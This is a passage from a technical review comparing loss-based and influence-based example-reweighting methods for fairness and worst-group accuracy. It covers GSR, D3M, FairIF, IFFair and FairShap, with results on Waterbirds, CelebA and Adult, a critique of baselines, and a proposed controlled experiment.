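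GSR generally gave more weight to minority groups and less to majority ones. The five Waterbirds images with the highest weights all came from minority groups, and the five with the lowest came from majority groups. But the groups' total weights remained unequal in GSR's best models, so it didn't simply balance them. Weights also varied widely within each group. Jo and colleagues found similar variation with POTER, which sets weights by feature similarity.

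Comparing full GSR with a version that omits the Hessian isolates the Hessian's effect, because both use the same held-out data, labels and last layer. Adding the Hessian raised average worst-group accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1.8. On Waterbirds, the version without it scored 97.7% overall and 87.5% in the worst group, while full GSR scored 94.9% and 92.9%. Some of the Hessian's apparent benefit may therefore come from giving up accuracy on other groups to gain it on the worst group.

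### Can weights improve the features?

To test how much GSR depends on features the network has already learned, Qiao and colleagues removed the minority groups from the network's initial training data, then applied the method as before. Worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.8% on Waterbirds and from 78.5% to 74.2% on MultiNLI. With ordinary training, it dropped to 32.6% and 9.0%, respectively. The network had learned many of the features needed to classify minority examples without seeing any during its initial training.

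They also retrained a whole network on coloured digits, but it had only about 5,000 parameters. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| | Whole network | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate inverse Hessian | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Rough approximation (LiSSA) | 80.2 | – |
| No Hessian | 91.9 | 91.1 |

Ordinary training scored 81.2%. The weights clearly affected the whole network, and an accurate Hessian helped most when every layer could change. A poor approximation of the Hessian was worse than leaving it out.

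Doing the same with a large network would take much longer. For the standard Waterbirds network, Qiao and colleagues estimate that one round of weight changes would take 18 hours with conjugate gradients or 3.6 hours with LiSSA. All 100 rounds of last-layer GSR took under five minutes. No one has tested whether accurate influence scores would improve the features of a large network.

### Wrong labels in the held-out data

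Qiao and colleagues randomly replaced up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out data with wrong ones, and GSR's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, GSR gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples weights near zero, whereas in the test without added errors it had given most correctly labelled minority examples high weights.

The test was easier than it may sound, because the held-out data made up only a tenth of the training set and the wrong labels affected at most 4% of it. The network had learned its features from the other nine tenths, whose labels were unchanged, and the target and validation sets also kept their original labels. Qiao and colleagues did not run a loss-based method under the same conditions. Their results support spending a limited labelling budget on the target set, but they don't show how well GSR would work if the target labels had similar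 errors.

### Deleting the examples that harm the worst group

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) retrain the whole network but delete examples instead of reweighting them, so the convergence theorems don't apply.

D3M uses TRAK to estimate how each training example affects the network's margin on labelled validation examples. TRAK compresses the gradients to save memory and averages its estimates over many models, typically 100, each trained on half of the data. D3M then averages the effects within each group and combines the averages, giving more weight to groups with high loss. Finally, it removes every training example whose combined score is negative and trains a new network on the rest.

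The first column below is for a version of CelebA where the task is to classify people as young or old. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Group-balanced last-layer retraining | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
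| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

*Just Train Twice* is a closer comparison for D3M than for GSR, because it and D3M both retrain the whole network. D3M scored higher on all four tasks, but its lead on Waterbirds is doubtful. *Just Train Twice* scored 63.6% in this comparison and 86.7% in the GSR paper, and with the higher figure D3M's lead would shrink from almost 24 points to half a point. D3M also used the validation group labels more fully, since it needed them to score every training example.

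On the age task, balancing the groups would have required deleting 30,000 of the 50,000 training images. D3M needed to delete only about 10,000, and it improved worst-group accuracy more efficiently than random deletion. Many of the images with the most harmful scores had wrong labels, and others belonged to recognisable types, such as young people with grey hair. When Jain and colleagues instead deleted all images of the five most harmful types, worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4%, so part of D3M's benefit came from choosing individual images.

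A version that uses no group labels scored 76.0% on the age task and 81.0% on Waterbirds. It automatically looks for validation examples that depend on unusual parts of the training data and treats them as a group. For MultiNLI, though, the researchers had to inspect the results to choose the relevant pattern.

### Language models

The argument that weights don't matter is weaker for the initial training of a language model. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so the model can't bring its loss to zero unless it memorises the text. If it doesn't, the weights affect which kinds of text it predicts best. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes methods that weight individual examples or whole sources of text, including a two-level algorithm for models with more than 20 billion parameters. Its list of possible uses includes improving fairness by giving more weight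 to underrepresented groups or less to overrepresented ones.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller data set, is closer to the conditions in which example weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, without a penalty on large parameters, and the effect of class weights again disappeared as training continued.

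*STaR-DRO* (2026) describes a method for weighting groups during fine-tuning. It treats weight decay (in effect a penalty on large parameters) as part of the method, because the decay controls how strongly the model can respond to the group weights. It recommends stronger decay when there are many groups or the groups have few examples. It also advises waiting until at least the second epoch to change the group weights. Early on, a group's loss may be high only because the model hasn't yet learned useful features, so weights that follow the losses could favour the wrong groups. The weights in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's study helped from the start, but they depended on class size and so didn't require reliable losses.

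## Fairness results when both kinds of weighting are run on the same data

For records about people, such as Adult and COMPAS, the loss-based method usually compared with influence-based weighting is ARL, whose adversary puts extra weight on regions of the data where the model makes large errors. The FairIF and IFFair papers report results for both ARL and influence-based methods.

### How FairIF sets its weights

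FairIF, a method by Wang and colleagues, first trains a model with equal weights and uses influence functions to estimate how each training example's weight affects the gaps between groups in true positive and true negative rates on a validation set. It then trains a new model with weights that should close both gaps. Only the validation set needs group labels.

Let t and u be the smooth versions of the two gaps. Let aᵢ and cᵢ be the estimated changes in t and u per unit of weight added to example i, and let εᵢ be the added weight, so that wᵢ = 1 + nεᵢ. FairIF looks for the values of εᵢ that minimise

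(t + Σᵢ aᵢεᵢ)² + (u + Σᵢ cᵢεᵢ)² + λ √(Σᵢ εᵢ²)

The first two terms are zero when the estimated gaps are closed. The third keeps the weights close to 1, where the linear estimate is most reliable.

A change in the weights that affects neither gap would only increase the third term, so the best solution contains no such change. Therefore εᵢ = p·aᵢ + q·cᵢ, with the same two numbers p and q for every example. Two examples with the same influence on each gap get the same weight, and an example with twice the influence on both gaps has its weight changed by twice as much. Li and Liu's programme mostly deletes examples, whereas FairIF moves nearly every weight a little, up as well as down. The formula allows negative weights, though a large enough λ makes them unlikely.

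### Results on personal records

Wang and colleagues used logistic regression on the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the equal-opportunity gap and the average odds difference in percentage points.

| | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.8 / 30.3 / 30.2 | 75.5 / 4.1 / 8.3 | 68.1 / 22.0 / 18.3 |
| ARL | 69.5 / 38.8 / 37.3 | 74.5 / 3.6 / 2.7 | 64.3 / 26.9 / 19.7 |
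| Li and Liu | 68.8 / 26.8 / 26.9 | 72.0 / 10.7 / 5.6 | 67.3 / 16.3 / 16.4 |
| FairIF | 69.0 / 26.5 / 17.0 | 74.7 / 2.4 / 1.7 | 67.5 / 21.8 / 15.6 |

ARL widened the equal-opportunity gap on Adult and COMPAS and narrowed it slightly on German Credit. FairIF had a smaller gap than ARL on all three datasets, and the smallest average odds difference of the seven methods tested. But it never had the smallest equal-opportunity gap. Li and Liu's method did better on COMPAS, where FairIF hardly improved on ordinary training. The smallest gaps on Adult (23.7 points) and German Credit (2.0 points) came from two methods that use group labels in training.

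The average odds difference is the mean of two gaps, so one can work out the second gap from the table. On Adult, FairIF reduced the gap in true negative rates from about 30 points to 7.5, but the gap in true positive rates only from 30.3 to 26.5. Most of the improvement was therefore among people who earned less than $50,000, and high-earning women gained little relative to high-earning men.

The accuracy difference between men and women on Adult was 17.4 points with ordinary training, 20.5 with ARL and 15.3 with FairIF. If the test set has the same share of women as the whole data set (32.5%), and accuracy is higher for women, each group's accuracy is roughly as follows.

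| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.1% | 81.5% |
| ARL | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| FairIF | 64.0% | 79.3% |

On these figures, ARL failed by its own standard, because the worse-off group did worse than under ordinary training. FairIF left that group's accuracy unchanged and narrowed the accuracy difference by lowering accuracy for women.

On German Credit the differences are too small to mean much. FairIF's gap was only 1.7 points smaller than ordinary training's. The data set has 201 women with good credit, so if a fifth of the data went into the test set, about 40 of them were in it. Changing the decision for one of those women would change their true positive rate by about 2.5 points.

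### Results on faces

For CelebA and FairFace, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and left out Li and Liu's method because it would have taken too much computation. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the equal-opportunity gap in percentage points.

| | CelebA, men and women | FairFace, Black and white |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.4 / 49.8 | 86.7 / 6.1 |
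| ARL | 95.1 / 41.1 | 86.6 / 1.3 |
| FairIF | 95.4 / 31.5 | 86.6 / 1.1 |

ARL narrowed the gap here, and on FairFace it did about as well as FairIF. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men are rare, and the model fits them poorly. Their true positive rate has to rise for the gap to close, so many of the photographs with high losses also have a large influence on fairness. FairIF gave its highest weights mainly to men with blond or white hair, and its lowest to blond women.

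FairIF's lead over ARL on CelebA was 9.6 points, but it depends on few people. Of the 1,749 blond men in CelebA, 362 are outside the training set, and roughly half of those, about 180, are in the test set. If both methods did equally well on blond women, FairIF's lead equals about 17 more blond men classified correctly. With a true positive rate near 50% for the 180 men, the standard error of that rate is 3.7 points. The lead is probably more than sampling error, but the published table has no measure of variation between training runs, which can also be large.

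FairIF's lead over ARL also depends on a large validation set with group labels. The full CelebA validation set has almost 20,000 photographs. FairIF's gap was 39.8 points with half of them and 37.5 points with a quarter. With a tenth, which would contain about 18 blond men, the gap was 47.5 points, larger than ARL's and close to that of ordinary training, and accuracy fell to 93.2%. ARL needs no group labels, so it could do better than FairIF when few labelled examples are available.

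FairIF improved fairness on CelebA less when the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. It reduced the equal-opportunity gap by 24% in a ResNet-18, 8% in a ResNet-34 and 10% in a ResNet-50, compared with 37% in the main experiment.

Some of the image figures contradict each other. The average odds difference is the average of two gaps, one of which is the equal-opportunity gap, so it must be at least half that gap. FairIF's equal-opportunity gap on CelebA is 31.5 points, which means its average odds difference must be at least 15.7, but the paper gives 12.2. On FairFace, men make up similar shares of the Black and white faces (56% and 59%). If the test photographs have about the same mix, the gaps in true positive and true negative rates reported for ARL and FairIF are small enough to keep the accuracy difference below 2 points, but the table gives 5.6 for ARL and 4.1 for FairIF. The order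 of the methods may still be right, but at least one measure in each of these rows must be wrong or follow a different definition.

Wang and colleagues also used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, which let them create three kinds of imbalance separately. They tested three networks on each kind. FairIF had a smaller equal-opportunity gap than ARL in eight of the nine cases and higher accuracy in all nine. Li and Liu's method had a smaller gap than FairIF in four cases. However, ordinary training already had a gap of under 2 points in seven cases, so there was little unfairness to remove.

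### IFFair's two variants

Yang and colleagues' method, IFFair, estimates how removing a training example would change each group's total loss, then lowers the weights of examples that appear to favour the privileged group. It calculates these effects on the training data, so every training example needs a group label.

IFFair-Uniform selects the examples whose removal would lower the unprivileged group's loss and raise the privileged group's. It gives all of them the same weight, between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise a sum of fairness gaps while limiting the loss of accuracy. The other variant, IFFair-Diverse, selects every example whose removal would change the groups' losses in the unprivileged group's favour, and uses a linear programme to set a separate weight for each. The programme has two main constraints, like Li and Liu's, so it too can be expected to set nearly every weight to 0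 or 1, although Yang and colleagues present it as finer-grained.

Using total losses causes a problem when the groups differ in size. Suppose there are 200 men and 100 women, and removing an example would raise everyone's loss by 0.001. The difference between the groups' average losses would stay the same, but the total loss would rise by 0.2 for men and 0.1 for women, so IFFair-Diverse would treat the example as biased against women and might delete it. The constraint on overall loss makes this less likely but doesn't correct the score.

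The tests used seven data sets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Law School, Communities and Crime, and two that the earlier comparisons did not use. Bank concerns customers' responses to a marketing campaign, and MEPS concerns the use of medical care. There were four fairness measures:

- the demographic parity gap,
- the gap in false positive rates,
- the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and
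- the gap in error rates.

The results cover 28 combinations of data set and measure. With logistic regression, IFFair-Uniform reduced unfairness by more than half in 17 of them and IFFair-Diverse in 19. Yang and colleagues report that IFFair beat other methods in 254 of 304 comparisons and had the best result in 10 of the 28 combinations. With a neural network, it won 85 of 106 comparisons and had the best result in 14 of 28 combinations.

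In a win count, a difference of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of ten points. On Adult, for example, IFFair-Diverse with a neural network reduced the gap in error rates only from 11.5 to 11.3 points. The four measures also come from the same predictions, so a single change to a model can produce several wins.

Yang and colleagues ran ARL only with logistic regression. The table gives the gap in error rates in percentage points, which is the measure closest to ARL's aim.

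| | ARL | IFFair-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| German Credit | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Law School | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Adult | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| COMPAS | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Communities and Crime | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| MEPS | 9.1 | 7.4 |

IFFair-Diverse had the smaller gap on all seven, though barely on Adult. ARL did better on at least one other measure. Its average gap in true and false positive rates on Law School was 6.1 points, compared with 7.2 for IFFair-Diverse.

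ARL seems to have hardly changed the model. On Bank, German Credit, Law School, COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and MEPS, its accuracy was within a point of ordinary training, and its F1 scores were very close. This may be because a logistic regression with few features can do little to fit some regions better without fitting others worse, or because the adversary had too little effect with the settings used. Either way, these results are weak evidence about what happens when a method puts much more weight on high losses.

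The neural-network results leave out ARL but include two influence-based methods. On Adult, a version of Li and Liu's method cut the gap in false positive rates from 11.3 to 2.1 points, whereas IFFair-Diverse cut it to 6.7 with almost the same accuracy. On COMPAS, IFFair-Diverse did better, cutting the gap from 8.0 to 2.7 points, while Li and Liu's method cut it to 4.4. Methods with nearly the same score and the same kind of linear programme can therefore differ by several points, so it is risky to attribute similar differences between ARL and IFFair to the use of influence.

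### Li and Liu's method as a rival

Researchers usually put more work into their own method than into its competitors, so it is useful to have other researchers test Li and Liu's method. Adrian Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Nuria Oliver compared it with their own method, FairShap, in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*.

FairShap scores examples with Shapley values, which come from game theory. An example's Shapley value is its average contribution to subsets of the training data of every size, whereas an influence function estimates its contribution only to the full set. Shapley values are usually very slow to compute, but an exact formula makes them quick to compute for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which decides each case from the most similar training examples.

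Suppose a classifier uses only the nearest neighbour, and a validation case has three training examples at increasing distances. The nearest and farthest have the same label as the case, and the middle one has a different label. The nearest example has a value of 5/6, the middle one −1/6 and the farthest 1/3. The values add up to 1 because the full set classifies the case correctly. The middle example has a negative value because it causes a mistake whenever the nearest one is absent.

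For equal opportunity, an example's score is its average value for disadvantaged people with positive labels, minus its average value for advantaged people with positive labels. FairShap rescales the scores into weights that average 1. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver also tested weights that use the same values to target overall accuracy, and Kamiran and Calders' weights, which depend on an example's group and label. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on 50 random splits of each data set. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the equal-opportunity gap in percentage points.

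| | Adult, sex | Adult, race | COMPAS, sex | COMPAS, race | German, sex | German, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 / 45.1 | 80.3 / 16.4 | 66.6 / 15.8 | 66.3 / 18.4 | 69.7 / 10.7 | 70.4 / 22.4 |
| Li and Liu | 78.7 / 15.9 | 79.7 / 4.2 | 66.3 / 12.9 | 66.0 / 16.5 | 69.7 / 10.7 | 70.4 / 22.4 |
| Group-and-label weights | 79.0 / 0.2 | 80.3 / 1.0 | 66.4 / 2.0 | 64.9 / 2.8 | 69.5 / 6.2 | 68.4 / 4.0 |
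| Shapley, accuracy target | 80.4 / 45.2 | 80.3 / 16.1 | 66.7 / 15.6 | 66.3 / 18.4 | 70.0 / 9.7 | 70.6 / 19.3 |
| Shapley, equal-opportunity target | 79.0 / 0.2 | 80.2 / 0.9 | 66.1 / 1.3 | 65.0 / 2.7 | 68.3 / 2.9 | 68.5 / 2.4 |

Li and Liu's method helped a lot on Adult and only slightly on COMPAS. On German Credit, its results are identical to those of ordinary training on every measure, so it probably changed no weights. The test put the method at a disadvantage because Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver copied settings that Li and Liu had chosen for their own data splits, and in some cases for a different sensitive attribute. The test also used decision trees, which lack the gradients that influence functions need, so the scores must have come from a different model than the one trained with the weights.

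FairShap's gaps on German Credit appear to be small because the model approved nearly everyone in many of the runs, which leaves almost no gap in true positive rates. About 70% of the people in the data have good credit, so approving everyone would be about 70% accurate, and FairShap's accuracy was between 68% and 69%. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for good and bad credit, fell from 0.52 to 0.46 for sex and 0.37 for age.

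### Score, target and group labels

ARL and the influence-based methods differ in the score that sets the weights, and also in their objectives and the source of their group information.

| | Score | Target | Group labels used to set weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | loss, through a simple adversary | high-loss regions | none |
| Li and Liu | influence function | gap in loss or predictions | validation set |
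| FairIF | influence function | gaps in true positive and true negative rates | validation set |
| IFFair | influence function | difference in total loss | training set |
| FairShap | Shapley value | gap in one or both rates | validation set |

Most of the reported measures are gaps between groups, which the influence-based methods are designed to close and ARL is not. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which would be a fairer test of ARL.

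The two Shapley rows are the best available evidence on how much the target matters, because they share a scoring method, a validation set and a final model. The gap between men and women on Adult was 45.2 points when the target was accuracy, about the same as with ordinary training, and 0.2 points when the target was equal opportunity. But only the equal opportunity target uses group labels, so the two rows differ in group information as well as in target.

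Group labels can also produce much of the fairness gain without any individual scores. Kamiran and Calders's group-and-label weights matched FairShap on Adult and came close on COMPAS. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with weights inversely proportional to the size of each combination of group and label. On COMPAS with a neural network, these weights reduced the average gap in true and false positive rates from 28.2 points to 7.6, compared with 11.8 for IFFair-Diverse, although accuracy was 2.5 points lower than IFFair's. A method that uses group labels could therefore beat ARL by a wide margin even if its individual scores were useless.

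*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compares several ways of setting group weights: adapting them during training, keeping them equal, making them inversely proportional to group size, and minimising the loss of the worst-off group. It also tests training a separate model on each group and keeping the fairest. This comparison is more even than the one between ARL and FairIF because the methods can all use group labels. But everyone in a group gets the same weight, so it can't test whether losses or influence scores are better for weighting individuals.

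Tuning also differed. Wang and colleagues tuned every method on the validation set, but it's unclear whether they chose ARL's settings for accuracy or for small gaps. Yang and colleagues adjusted two settings to balance fairness against accuracy for IFFair, and their graphs show a range of results for it but mostly a single result for each competitor. The competitors might have achieved a better balance if their settings had been adjusted in the same way.

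### Weak baselines and the Adult data set

All seven methods in the FairIF comparison had accuracies between 68% and 71% on Adult, below the roughly 75% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports 85% for a standard logistic regression.

If ordinary training gave men higher true and false positive rates, as it usually does on Adult, the gaps reported in the FairIF paper imply that it predicted high incomes for about 45% of the men who had low ones, possibly because it gave high and low earners equal total weight or because the model saw only a few features. The gap in false positive rates would then have been about 30 points, compared with 11.3 for the ordinary neural network of Yang and colleagues. FairIF reduced it to 7.5, so much of its improvement on Adult may have come from fixing a problem that a better baseline would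 not have had.

The IFFair comparison has a similar oddity. On Bank, logistic regression had a lower accuracy than the neural network (70% against 97%) but a higher AUC (0.974 against 0.943). It ranked the customers better but made ten times as many mistakes, which suggests that the cut-off between positive and negative predictions was badly placed. On Law School, the accuracies were 71% and 91%, but the AUCs were almost equal. Changing example weights can move the cut-off, which changes every fairness measure based on decisions. A reweighted model may therefore look fairer for reasons that have little to do with which individuals were given more weight.

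Even with a good baseline, Adult is an unusual test. Ding and colleagues rebuilt it from the original survey, with exact incomes instead of a single cut-off at $50,000. That cut-off was at the 76th percentile of all incomes, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that always predicted a low income for women would therefore be right about 89% of the time for them. The standard logistic regression was 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, both higher than its overall accuracy.

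The two fairness aims conflict on Adult. A method that gives more weight to badly served people should favour men, as IRW apparently did, while the equal-opportunity gap mainly affects high-earning women. Moturu and colleagues say that their difficulty-based method, LiLAW, can make a model fairer when a group's disadvantage shows up as harder or more ambiguous examples. On Adult, that is true of high-earning women but not of women in general. A loss-based method that widens the equal-opportunity gap on Adult, as ARL did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, might narrow it on data where the disadvantaged group also has more errors.

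Results also change with the income cut-off. Ding and colleagues varied it from $6,000 to $70,000 and applied three existing fairness methods. Enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, which is close to the median income, than near $50,000. At high cut-offs, there were so few positive examples that wide confidence intervals for equal opportunity made the methods hard to compare. A test set of 15,060 people, like the one Li and Liu used, would include about 550 high-earning women. At a true positive rate of 60%, the standard error for women alone would be 2.1 points, so FairIF's 0.3-point lead over Li and Liu's method on Adult could easily be due to chance.

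### An experiment that would isolate the score

A fair test would change only the order in which examples receive weight. ACSIncome, a replacement for Adult that Ding and colleagues built from later census data, is large enough for such a test. It has about 1.6 million records, 37% of them for people with high incomes. A test set of 100,000 would contain about 37,000 such people. If a third of them were women, the standard error of an equal-opportunity gap would be about half a percentage point.

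The experiment could start with a regularised logistic regression, for which influence estimates are fairly accurate and example weights still affect the trained model. After ordinary training, the researchers would record each training example's loss and its fairness influence. They would then assign the same preset list of weights twice, once in order of loss and once in order of influence, as in this invented case with four examples.

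| Example | Loss | Estimated reduction in the gap from more weight | Weight by loss | Weight by influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.2 | −0.03 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Both versions use the same four weights, so neither can have an advantage from changing the weights more strongly. For each version, the researchers would retrain the same model equally often and make the same number of attempts to choose how far the weights spread from 1, using the same labelled validation set. They could also allow the loss-based order to be reversed, so that well-fitted examples get more weight, since this might work better on the validation set.

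The two versions would still differ in how they use the validation group labels. The influence-based version uses them to score every example, while the loss-based version uses them only to choose its settings. A second pair of runs without any group labels would remove this difference. Both versions would then aim to lower the average of the highest losses, one by weighting examples by their own loss and the other by weighting them by their estimated effect on that average. Li and colleagues came close to this when they compared IRW with CVaR, but the two methods also differed in how many examples received any weight.

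A hybrid rule that ranks examples by loss but puts those with harmful influence last would help explain any difference between the scores. If it did as well as the full influence score, then only the direction of an example's influence would matter, and errors in its estimated size would be much less important.

The results should include each group's true positive and false positive rates, as well as the gaps and worst-group accuracy, because a gap can narrow mainly when one group does worse, as it did in the simulations of Ionescu and colleagues. Repeating the experiment with several income cut-offs and in different states would help show whether the results depend on the $50,000 cut-off or on the state. Ding and colleagues found that both the gaps and the effects of fairness methods varied greatly from state to state.

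Two further controls would take little extra work. The first assigns the same weights to examples at random, because random weights alone almost matched the one-step score in one of Ren and colleagues' tests. The second shuffles the influence-based weights among training examples with the same group and label. Each combination of group and label then keeps its total weight, but an example's weight no longer depends on its own influence score. If the shuffled weights narrowed the gap just as much, the influence scores would only be rebalancing the groups, which Kamiran and Calders's formula can do without computing a Hessian.
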